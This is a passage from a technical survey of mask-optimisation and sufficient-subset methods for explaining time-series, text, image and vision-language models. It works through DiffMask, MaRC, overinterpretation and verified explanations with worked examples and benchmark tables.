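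Dynamask has done poorly on newer benchmarks. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that Dynamask's AUPRC ranged from 0.14 to 0.44 on five datasets, compared with 0.47 to 0.87 for TimeX, which trains a second model to imitate the original on masked inputs. In *TimeSAE* (2026), Dynamask's average rank for faithfulness was 8.0 and TIMING's was 3.5.

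Other papers still see promise in the approach. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) favours Dynamask and ExtrMask because their scores vary less from hour to hour and rise as organ failure approaches. But Dynamask can penalize jumps in its scores directly, so their steadiness is weak evidence that they are accurate. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that Dynamask's use of nearby values is almost the right design for forecasting, but finds the method only partly reliable at identifying which variables influence the forecast.

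A mask over time steps also can't isolate a rhythm that runs through the whole series, such as a tremor in a motion recording. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) addresses this with XACT, which learns masks over time and frequency together.

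## Masks for text and vision-language models

A language model first looks up each token's embedding (a list of numbers) in a table. It is trained only on embeddings from that table. A mask value of 0.5 produces a point halfway between a word's embedding and the replacement embedding. That point usually matches no word, so training does not determine how the model responds to it.

Fading a word may not remove it either. If the embedding of "good" is (2, −1) and the replacement is (0, 0), a mask value of 0.1 gives (0.2, −0.1), and a later layer can recover the original embedding by multiplying by 10. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, point out that only a mask value of exactly 0 is guaranteed to remove a token, because any other value may leak information.

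### What replaces a removed word

| Replacement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (close the gap) | Every remaining token is a real word | Later words shift position, and no half-removed state exists |
| Mask token | Some models saw it in training | Those models learned to guess the hidden word |
| Padding token | It has no meaning of its own | The model may never have processed it |
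| Zero vector | It needs no training | The model may not treat it as neutral |
| Learned vector | It can suit the model | It can contain the answer |

The language model BERT learned to predict words that had been replaced by a mask token. If the surrounding words make the missing word obvious, BERT can restore it, much as an image infiller can rebuild a removed object. Many models that generate text have no mask token.

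In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) mask text with padding tokens, which are normally used to bring short texts up to a fixed length. They reason that a model learns to treat padding as uninformative because padding appears regardless of what the text is about. However, many programs make the model skip padding, so it learns nothing about these tokens.

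De Cao and colleagues reject the zero vector as a replacement because using it assumes that zero carries no information. Their method, DiffMask, learns the replacement vector along with the masks.

### One sentence, deleted and preserved

Suppose a classifier gives "The film was not good" a 0.95 probability of being negative. In this invented example, each replaced word adds 0.1 to the deletion objective, and each kept word adds 0.1 to the preservation objective. Lower values are better for both. A dash marks a replaced word.

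| Text | Probability of "negative" | Deletion objective | Preservation objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was not good | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.45 |
| The film was – good | 0.05 | **0.15** | 0.35 |
| The film was not – | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| The film was – – | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| – – – not good | 0.93 | 1.23 | **−0.73** |
| – – – not – | 0.65 | 1.05 | −0.55 |
| – – – – – | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

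The deletion mask marks only "not", while the preservation mask marks "not good". Removing "not" leaves a positive sentence, but hiding both words leaves the classifier undecided. A very low score after a deletion can therefore mean that the edit reversed the meaning of the text, not just that it removed evidence.

### Hard concrete gates

Searching for a mask over text requires mask values that are often exactly 0 but still have a gradient, and hard concrete gates provide both. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) introduced these gates to remove unnecessary weights from networks, and DiffMask applies them to words.

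Each word has a learned number *a*, and a high value makes the model likely to receive the word. With DiffMask's settings, each step of the search computes a mask value as follows:

1. Draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1.
2. Compute *s* = sigmoid((ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) + *a*)/0.2), which is usually close to 0 or 1.
3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.2 to 1 by computing 1.2·*s* − 0.2.
4. Replace any negative value with 0.

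For *a* = 0, random draws of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give mask values of 0, 0.4 and 0.98. (The DiffMask paper's formula swaps the two ends of the stretch. The steps above follow Louizos and colleagues.)

The random draw doesn't depend on *a*, so the gradient can pass through the other steps to *a*. The probability that the gate is open, meaning above 0, also has a simple formula:

sigmoid(*a* + 0.32)

This probability is 16% for *a* = −2, 58% for *a* = 0 and 91% for *a* = 2. The penalty adds up these probabilities, as with ContraLSP's gates for time series.

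DiffMask also adjusts its penalty weight instead of fixing it. It minimizes the number of open gates while requiring the model's output to stay within a chosen distance of the original. The weight on that distance rises while the output is too far away and falls once it is close enough.

De Cao and colleagues checked the gates against an exact search on film-review sentences of up to 25 words, fitting a separate mask to each sentence. The gates found a smallest sufficient set for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE, which estimates gradients from strictly on/off draws.

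### Masks that exploit hindsight

De Cao and colleagues then argued that even a perfect search can give a misleading explanation. They trained a small network to read up to ten digits and decide whether one given digit appears more often than another. It was right more than 99% of the time.

Suppose the digits are 8, 3, 8, 1, 8 and the question is whether there are more 8s than 1s. Keeping one 8 preserves the answer "yes", so the smallest preservation mask marks one 8. The smallest deletion mask marks two 8s, because removing them leaves one 8 and one 1. Neither mask marks the 1, although the network must count the 1s to answer such questions reliably.

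De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. Testing many edits can show that a digit was unnecessary, but the network had to process the digit before reaching an answer.

They could work out the correct explanation for this network. Its first layer separated the two digits in the question from all the others, which left the counting to the next layer, so the explanation should give equal credit to every occurrence of those two digits. The table shows how far each method's scores for the first layer's outputs were from this answer, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 0.69.

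| Method | Divergence from the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Exact search | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Noise per word | 0.24 |
| Information bottleneck (IBA) | 0.18 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

DiffMask avoids the bias by training a predictor on many examples to produce each mask from the network's hidden layers. When De Cao and colleagues instead fitted its gates to a single example, the masks resembled those from exact search. For a question about where a football team practised, exact search discarded the question and kept little more than the answer.

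The learned replacement vector can also be fitted to an output that is already known. When De Cao and colleagues fitted both the vector and the mask to one sentence, the search masked every hidden state in every layer, because the vector alone could produce the right output. ExtrMask's learned replacements carry the same risk for time series. It is safer to fit the vector on many texts and keep it fixed while explaining a new one.

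Hindsight bias doesn't make a preservation mask wrong, because a single 8 is enough for the answer "yes". But it is a mistake to read the mask as a record of which digits the network used.

### How much noise each word can bear

*Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to word embeddings instead of fading them. After a little noise is added to the embedding of "funny", the nearest word is still "funny". As the noise increases, the embedding could have come from many words, so noise removes information that fading may preserve.

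The method learns a noise size *σ*ᵢ for each word while trying to keep a chosen hidden state *h* the same. If *h̃* is the hidden state with noise, the search minimizes

−Σ ln *σ*ᵢ + average of ‖*h̃* − *h*‖²/(*K*·λ·*v*)

Here *K* is the number of values in an embedding, and *v* is the usual variance of the hidden state. The first term rewards noise, the second penalizes its effect, and λ sets the trade-off between them.

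A simple case shows what the noise sizes mean. Suppose noise of size *σ* in one word changes the hidden state by *c*·*σ*² on average, after dividing by *v*. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

*σ* = √(*K*·λ/(2*c*))

If *c* is 100 times as large for "funny" as for "it", the best noise size for "funny" is a tenth of that for "it". If the hidden state does not depend on a word, *c* is 0 and the best noise size is infinite.

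Because the target is a hidden state, the method can show how much each layer retains about a word. In one film-review sentence, the last layer of a heavily regularized transformer retained only the word "rare". With half the penalty on its weights, it also retained "charm". The heatmaps showing this are only examples. The method came third of five on the digit task, where De Cao and colleagues used their own version of the code.

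*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) raises another objection. The noise size shows how much a word contributes but not which class it supports, and it doesn't capture relationships between words. In "not good", for example, both words might tolerate little noise, but the noise sizes wouldn't show that "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

### Marking whole phrases

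Brinner and Zarrieß want masks that cover phrases, because the meaning of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. Even when there is no "not", they argue, a reader needs the surrounding words to confirm this. Their method, MaRC, gives each word a weight *w*ᵢ and a width *σ*ᵢ, and computes the mask value of word *j* as

*m*ⱼ = sigmoid(Σ *w*ᵢ·exp(−(*i* − *j*)²/*σ*ᵢ))

so each word also influences its neighbours. For example, suppose a word has a weight of 3, and the other words contribute −2 at its position and at the next one. Its own mask value is 0.73. With a width of 4, the next word's value is 0.58, but with a width of 0.5 it is only 0.17.

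The search minimizes

−ln *p*(marked words) + ln *p*(other words) + α₁·(average of *m*)² − α₂·(average of ln *σ*)

where *p* is the class probability when padding replaces everything else. The first two terms combine preservation and deletion, the third keeps the mask small and the last favours wide phrases. Lowering the second probability from 0.01 to 0.001 improves the loss by 2.3, while raising the first from 0.9 to 1 improves it by only 0.1. The deletion term therefore keeps pushing the mask to include more evidence after the marked words are already sufficient.

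A token's number in the vocabulary has no gradient, but its embedding does. The gradient for a word's mask value is

∂*f*/∂*m*ᵢ = Σₖ (∂*f*/∂*z*ᵢₖ) × (*x*ᵢₖ − *b*ᵢₖ)

where *k* runs over the numbers in the embedding, *x* is the original word, *b* the padding and *z* their mixture. If the model splits a word into several tokens, they share one mask value, and the search adds up their gradients. From there the gradient passes to the weights and widths. The search also adds noise to the embeddings and sets random mask values to 0 or 1 at each step.

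### Comparing masks with human rationales

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justified a positive or negative label. The BERT classifier was trained on the labels, without the marked passages. The first three columns measure agreement with people. Word F1 combines the share of selected words that people marked with the share of marked words that the method selected. Phrase F1 does the same for whole phrases, and counts two phrases as a match when they overlap on more than half of the text they cover together.

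The last two columns show the drop in class probability, averaged over selections of 5% to 95% of the words. A smaller drop is better when only the selected words are kept, and a larger drop is better when they are removed.

| Method | Word F1 | Average precision | Phrase F1 | Fall, selected words kept | Fall, selected words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.469 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
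| MaRC without the width term | 0.447 | 0.425 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Hiding words in turn | 0.432 | 0.448 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.380 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients (better version) | 0.431 | 0.381 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | 0.439 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

MaRC agreed best with people on all three measures. Shapley sampling, which adds words in random orders and records how each one changes the output, was clearly best on both tests of the classifier.

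People marked 31.4% of the words on average. If that share were the same in every review, selecting every word would give a word F1 of 0.478, so MaRC's word F1 is less impressive than it looks. Average precision is more informative because a random ranking would score only about 0.31. The low phrase F1 means that MaRC missed most of the phrases people marked.

Agreement with people also doesn't show that a mask describes the classifier. Dropping MaRC's width term, which favors phrases, almost halved the phrase F1, but removing the selected words then lowered the probability slightly more. Much of the agreement on phrases therefore comes from the width term. MaRC is also slow, taking two to three minutes per text.

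### Which score to preserve for a whole answer

A model that generates text outputs one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities, so 20 tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12. Programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, but the sum still includes terms for many tokens that follow from grammar or from earlier words.

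Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, deal with this for models that answer questions about images. They run the model on the original image and on a fully blurred copy, giving it the same answer text both times. For each token they compute

ln(probability with the image) − ln(probability with the blurred image)

The table applies this to part of an answer naming a painter. The probabilities are invented.

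| Token | With the image | With the blurred image | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| by | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Leonardo | 0.80 | 0.02 | 3.69 |
| da | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Vinci | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The average probability falls only from 0.93 to 0.77, even though the model can no longer identify the painter. "Vinci" stays likely because "Leonardo da" comes before it. Xing and colleagues therefore keep only the tokens whose difference exceeds a threshold, and use the sum of their log-probabilities as the target score. They always leave out the first token, which often depends on the image but mainly determines the sentence's structure.

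This score depends on the original wording. If a mask makes the model switch from "erect" to "upright" when describing a dog's ears, the score falls even though the meaning is the same.

### Masks for vision-language models

Xing and colleagues learn the image mask with a simplified version of iGOS++ that uses one mask for both deletion and preservation. An extra penalty, which fades during the search, makes the early steps more stable. Using one mask cuts the time per image from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds but makes scores slightly worse on most tests.

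They tested the choice of tokens on LLaVA-1.5 with three sets of questions. Each cell gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better).

| Target score or replacement | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected tokens, blur | 0.366, 0.811 | 0.292, 0.953 | 0.402, 0.965 |
| Whole answer, blur | 0.403, 0.784 | 0.286, 0.906 | 0.409, 0.967 |
| Selected tokens, blank image | 0.407, 0.644 | 0.317, 0.805 | 0.403, 0.837 |

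Selecting tokens helped on MMVP but made little difference on CV-Bench. The replacement mattered more, at least for the insertion score.

Some answers hardly depend on the image. For a quarter of the MMVP questions, blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30%. A mask can't reveal the visual evidence for such an answer, so Xing and colleagues kept only questions for which the image clearly mattered to every model. That left 34% to 47% of each set, and their results apply only to these questions.

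The masks can help explain a model's mistakes. When asked about a flower's colour, LLaVA-OneVision wrongly answered "yellow", and the mask marked the centre of the flower instead of the petals. But Xing and colleagues also found cases where the answer was correct and the mask marked seemingly irrelevant regions.

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) explains generated tokens by dividing the image into segments instead of using a continuous mask. It searches for an ordered list of segments whose successive combinations score highest.

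### Prompts and long contexts

The two-dogs problem also occurs in prompts. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Removing only "doctor" or only "patient" changes the story little, because the model can infer one from the other. Scoring words one at a time would therefore make "his" look most important.

XPrompt searches for a fixed number of tokens whose joint removal makes the original answer least likely. It avoids fractional masks because they need many compute-intensive gradient calculations and can lose quality when rounded to on/off values. It computes one gradient on the full prompt, removes the tokens with the largest gradients, then tries swapping removed tokens with retained ones and keeps the swaps that lower the answer's probability.

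That single gradient can miss the pairs XPrompt is meant to find. In the toy model where either piece is enough, the gradient for each piece is zero while the other is fully present, so "doctor" and "patient" could both start with low priority. The random swaps can still reach them, but the same gradient guides which swaps are tried.

A common alternative for long contexts is to score each passage by removing it alone, which takes 1,000 runs for 1,000 passages. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to approximate all these scores. Even exact scores would have the doctor-and-patient problem if two passages contained the same fact, because removing either one would leave the fact in the context. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also scores prompt tokens individually, by dropping the information each one contributes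 to the probability of the whole response.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that the usual tests measure the likelihood of the original response without checking whether the answer is correct. They therefore count a passage as important if removing it makes the original wording unlikely, even if the model still answers correctly.

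## Discrete search for minimal sufficient subsets

A discrete search either keeps a feature or removes it completely, so it avoids the half-faded words and pixels that gradient descent needs. It can also explain a model whose gradients are unavailable, such as one behind a web interface. But the number of possible subsets is huge, so practical methods examine only a small share of them.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the model's score at or above a threshold when average values replace all the others. Their search has three steps:

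1. Remove the feature whose loss leaves the score highest, and repeat until no features are left.
2. Put the features back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, and stop as soon as the score reaches the threshold. The restored features are the first subset.
3. Set that subset aside and repeat on the rest, until the remaining features can't reach the threshold.

### A worked example

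Suppose a model can reach a decision in two ways. Features A and B contribute 0.45 and 0.40 to the first, while C, D and E contribute 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 to the second. The score is the larger of the two sums, and the threshold is 0.8. The table shows the score after each possible removal, with the chosen removal in bold.

| Features left | Without A | Without B | Without C | Without D | Without E |
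|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | **0.90** | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B, C, D, E | – | **0.90** | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| C, D, E | – | – | 0.55 | 0.60 | **0.65** |
| C, D | – | – | 0.30 | **0.35** | – |
| C | – | – | **0** | – | – |

A and B tie in the first row, and the program takes whichever comes first. Putting features back gives a score of 0.35 with C, 0.65 with C and D, and 0.90 with C, D and E, so C, D and E form the first subset. A and B together still score 0.85 without the other features, so the search continues and returns them as the second subset.

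Checking the intact input takes one model call, and the first round takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. Checking A and B takes one more and the second round takes three, for a total of 20. Step 2 needs no new calls because the program has already scored those subsets. Testing every subset would take 32 calls. The difference is small here but grows quickly with the number of features *p*, since the first round takes *p*(*p* + 1)/2 calls and testing every subset takes 2^*p*.

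### Minimal and smallest subsets

The first subset in the example has three features, although A and B together reach the threshold. It is minimal, because dropping any one of its features takes the score below 0.8, but it isn't the smallest. Carter and colleagues prove that every subset their method returns is minimal in this sense. This holds because, when only that subset was left, even the least harmful removal took the score below the threshold.

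The proof covers only single removals. If a review contains two negations that cancel out, removing one reverses the meaning, but removing both restores it. A subset can therefore pass the one-at-a-time test and still be larger than necessary. Because the score can recover in this way, step 1 continues to the end instead of stopping when the score first falls below the threshold.

Carter and colleagues also tested the method on 422 networks that predict the binding of transcription factors, proteins that attach to short DNA patterns. Biologists have catalogued many of these patterns, so the correct answer is partly known. The method's subsets matched the catalogued patterns significantly better than subsets based on integrated gradients, LIME or hiding features one at a time.

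### Removing pixels in batches

The image classifier Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the first round would need about 4 billion calls. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) replaces the trial removals with the gradient of the score with respect to the mask. One backward pass estimates the effect of removing each remaining pixel, and the search removes the 100 pixels with the most favourable estimates. It empties the image in about 900 passes, then puts back blocks of 100 pixels until the score reaches the threshold. A batch of 32 images takes one to two minutes on ten graphics cards.

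The result always reaches the threshold, but it may contain unnecessary pixels because the gradient is only an estimate and the search restores pixels in blocks. The batched search follows the same gradient as a learned mask, so it can also assemble adversarial patterns, although it can't do so by dimming pixels slightly.

### Overinterpretation

Carter and colleagues first looked for overinterpretation (confident predictions from pixels that mean nothing to people) in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. With the original search and a 99% confidence threshold, the average subset for three networks contained 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or about 22 to 26 pixels.

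On ImageNet, the batched search kept Inception v3's confidence at 90% or more using only 9.1% of the image on average. Many of the pixels it kept lay outside the object. They traced the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light.

Four people tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 photographs from the pixels that the search had ranked highest. They were right 19% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40% with 30%, and 68% with 50%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The ResNet18 network was right 94.8% of the time with 5% of the pixels, almost the same as its 95.2% on whole images. This is partly expected, because the search chose pixels to preserve the network's predictions.

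### Search artifacts or real signals?

Carter and colleagues tested whether the subsets contain real information about the classes by training new networks on the chosen pixels alone and evaluating them on pixels chosen in the same way from new images. The table gives their accuracy.

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet18, 5% of pixels | ImageNet, Inception v3, 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, whole images | 95.2% | 77.2% |
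| Original network, chosen pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| New network, chosen pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Original network, random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| New network, random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

They conclude that the subsets are valid statistical patterns in the data, because the new networks perform almost as well as networks given the full inputs.

Another possible explanation is that the choice of pixels itself reveals the original network's answer, even if the pixels contain little evidence, because that network also guided the choice in the test images. The CIFAR-10 results suggest this, since accuracy depended more on which network chose the pixels than on which network classified them. ResNet20, a smaller network, is right 92.5% of the time on whole images. When it was trained on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had chosen, its accuracy rose to 94.9%, close to ResNet18's own. In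 the reverse test, ResNet18's accuracy fell to 92.5% on pixels that ResNet20 had chosen.

Random pixels can't leak an answer in this way, so the last row is better evidence of a real signal. On ImageNet, the new network is only seven percentage points more accurate on chosen pixels than on random ones. But random pixels cover the whole photograph and give a coarse view of the object, so this result doesn't show that sky or table edges would be enough.

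The subsets also transfer poorly without retraining. A second ResNet18, trained from different starting weights, classified only 25.8% of the first one's subsets correctly. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the data contain many different patterns a network could learn, but the result could also arise if each subset depended on quirks of one network.

The search method clearly affects some details of the subsets, including their location. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of how the program broke ties, and they moved towards the centre when it broke ties at random. A map of the subsets is therefore a poor guide to which parts of the image the network relies on.

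A more direct test would be to run the search for a randomly assigned class in each image, then train a new network to predict that class from the chosen pixels. If the network succeeded on new images, the choice of pixels would be leaking the label.

Small subsets seem to be a warning sign. Misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them. Randomly blanking a fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the subsets larger. It also raised accuracy on corrupted images by five to six percentage points, but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary ones.

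### Input reduction for text

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) had already found similar behaviour in language models. Its method, input reduction, uses the gradient to find the least important word, deletes it without leaving a placeholder, and repeats this as long as the prediction stays the same. To find very short inputs, it follows up to five candidate deletions at each step.

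In one example, a network had to find the answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" in a paragraph. Input reduction left the paragraph unchanged and shortened the question to "did". The network still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues applied the method to questions about paragraphs (SQuAD), pairs of sentences with a logical relation (SNLI), and questions about images (VQA). They asked people to do the same tasks with the original and the reduced text, using only examples the network had answered correctly. They also retrained the networks to be uncertain about reduced inputs and repeated the test. The SNLI accuracies in the table are averages over the dataset's three classes.

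| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words left | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Average words left after retraining | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| People's accuracy, original text | 81% | 69% | 76% |
| People's accuracy, reduced text | 32% | 47% | 41% |
| People's accuracy, reduced text after retraining | 52% | 49% | 52% |

Retraining barely changed the networks' accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". The original behaviour was therefore partly due to the networks' overconfidence on unfamiliar text.

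But some reduced inputs probably reflect real regularities in the data. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a network with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. They also cite earlier research in which a model learned SNLI's labels from only one of the two sentences in each pair.

### Comparing search methods on text

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares search methods by allowing each the same number of passes through the network, typically 1,000. Random search tries random subsets and keeps the best. Parallel local search starts from ten random subsets and, from each, repeatedly tries a neighbouring subset, moving only if it is better. Gradient search resembles Fong and Vedaldi's method, but samples an on/off mask at every step.

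The researchers also trained a second set of networks on a mixture of complete texts and texts with most of the words hidden. This lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average. The table shows the fall in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points, averaged over four subset sizes. A small fall is better when only the selected words remain, and a large fall is better when they are removed. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage.

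| | SNLI, words kept, ordinary network | SNLI, words kept, trained with gaps | BoolQ, words removed, ordinary network | BoolQ, words removed, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Gradient search | 17.6 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 17.7 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

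Gradient search did worse than random search in all 20 comparisons across five datasets, and only parallel local search did consistently better than random search. This is good evidence for discrete search on text. Photographs have far more features, so random search would probably do much worse on them.

The first two columns show how much unfamiliar inputs can distort an explanation. The search found words that preserved all the confidence of the ordinary SNLI networks, but the best subsets lost 14 points for networks trained on text with gaps. Hase and colleagues argue that an ordinary network's response to text full of gaps depends partly on its random starting weights, which users don't expect to influence an explanation.

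Training with gaps reduces the problem, but the explanation then applies to the retrained network, which doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one. For ordinary networks, Hase and colleagues recommend using mask tokens or making the network's attention layers ignore the hidden words. In one test, replacing words with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using mask tokens.

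### Showing several subsets of one image

A discrete search can look for many subsets of the same photograph when it works with 49 patches instead of 50,000 pixels. Shitole and colleagues use beam search, starting from the patches that a heatmap ranks highest. At each step, the search tries adding other highly ranked patches to each combination and keeps the best 3 or 15 combinations, until the combinations reach 90% of the original confidence.

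It is unclear how often an image has several separate subsets, because two tables in the paper disagree. For the wider search with no shared patches, the most common number of subsets is two in one table, but the other shows that 79% of images have only one. When two subsets may share a patch, the most common number is three in one table and one in the other.

Shitole and colleagues display the results as a structured attention graph. The top row shows up to three sufficient subsets that overlap as little as possible. Below each subset are the versions with one patch missing, each with the network's confidence. Further rows remove more patches until the confidence drops below 40%. A large drop in confidence shows that the missing patch was important in that combination.

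In the user study described earlier, students judged which of two partly hidden images would score higher. Those who used the graphs were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which was not true of those who saw heatmaps. Another group saw only the top row of subsets and did significantly worse than those with the full graph. People therefore benefited from seeing what happens when a patch is missing, though this is very close to what they were asked to judge.

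### Subsets with guarantees

All the subsets described so far are sufficient only for the replacements that the search tried. Abductive explanations, in contrast, hold for every value the other features can take, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one input can have several of them. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) develops a theory of "sufficient reasons" for classifiers expressible as Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

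Verification programs can't test every possible value, so they calculate ranges. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give an example with the inputs (0, 1, 1), for which the network scores 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. If the last two inputs stay at 1 and the first can be anything from 0 to 1, a neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 outputs between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so fixing the last two inputs at 1 guarantees class 2.

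To find a minimal subset, the program starts with all the features fixed and tries to free each one in turn, freeing it only if the guarantee still holds. Fixing extra features can never break a guarantee, so after one pass, no smaller subset of the result would work. Trying the features in a different order may still lead to a different, smaller subset.

Bassan and colleagues' guarantee holds only while the free features stay within a limited distance of their original values, so it doesn't cover removing the features. If no change of that size can alter the label, even the empty set counts as sufficient.

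### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald et al., 2019) studies a more lenient requirement. A set of features is δ-relevant if fixing those features and choosing the rest at random preserves the output with probability at least δ.

For example, the rule "(*x*₁ and *x*₂) or not *x*₃" outputs true when all three variables are true. With nothing fixed, the output is true with probability 62.5%. Fixing *x*₁ to true raises this to 75%, and fixing both *x*₁ and *x*₂ raises it to 100%. Fixing only *x*₃ lowers it to 25%.

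For thresholds of at least 50% but below 100%, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most *k* features exists is thought to be harder than an NP-complete problem. A program must search through the subsets and, for each one, count the settings of the other features that preserve the output. The search remains hard even when random sampling makes the counting manageable.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee finding a sufficient subset whose size is within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of the smallest, where *d* is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning all the features already guarantees a factor of *d*. For *d* = 10,000 and α = 0.1, *d*^(1−α) is almost 4,000, so even the best possible guarantee is hardly useful. This is a worst-case result, and small subsets may still be easy to find for many real networks.

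### How far verification scales

Finding a minimal subset with a guarantee is easier than finding the smallest one, but it still takes one verification query per feature, and each query is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs ranges that enclose the original network's outputs, so any guarantee for it also holds for the original.

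A failed query on the smaller network is inconclusive, so the program restores some of the detail and tries again. The subset shrinks as the network grows. In experiments, this method produced smaller subsets in less time than earlier verification methods. Subsets from methods without guarantees usually failed the same sufficiency test.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses calculated bounds to discard irrelevant features without choosing an order in which to test them. The paper presents this as the first such method to scale to large networks while reducing the size of the explanation. On medium and large networks, it found smaller subsets than the earlier method VeriX+ and ran faster.

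*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) states that verification queries "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". Its method explains only neural additive models, which add up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature. The number of queries it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features might need around ten queries instead of 1,000.

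### Discrete search or a learned mask?

| | Values | Cost of one explanation | Access needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask (2017) | 0 to 1 | 300 gradient steps | gradients | none |
| Sufficient input subset | on/off | about *p*²/2 runs for the first subset | scores only | sufficient for one replacement, and no single feature can go |
| Batched version | on/off | about *p*/100 gradient steps | gradients | sufficient for one replacement |
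| Parallel local search | on/off | 1,000 runs | scores only | none |
| Verified subset | on/off | one proof per feature | the network's weights | sufficient for every allowed replacement |

On/off values make a subset easier to check than a learned mask, because the user can run the network on exactly the features shown. But they don't prevent artifacts, since a search over single pixels, with or without gradients, can still assemble a scattered pattern that exploits the network. Searching over patches or whole words leaves fewer such patterns, but the "did" example shows that even a single word can be misleading.

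For a short text, parallel local search is a good default. For a photograph, beam search over patches is practical if a coarse answer is enough, while a learned mask can follow finer shapes. The two approaches are easy to combine, since any heatmap can supply the order in which step 2 restores the features. Carter and colleagues tried this with integrated gradients and LIME, and the subsets were sufficient but much larger than those from their own search.

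## Checking that a mask marks real evidence

A mask search adjusts the mask until the target score changes, so a changed score shows only that the search worked. Without a defence against adversarial patterns, Wagner and colleagues' search succeeded every time for classes that weren't in the photograph. A useful check therefore makes a change that could disrupt an artifact but would probably leave real evidence intact.

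### Seven checks

1. Harden the mask. Round every value to 0 or 1 and run the network again. In the earlier linear example, setting the unhelpful pixels to 0.9 raised the score by 5. Rounding turns each 0.9 into 1, which restores the original image and wipes out the gain. A loss like this means that the network was responding to half-faded pixels. Trying several cut-offs shows whether the result depends on one of them.
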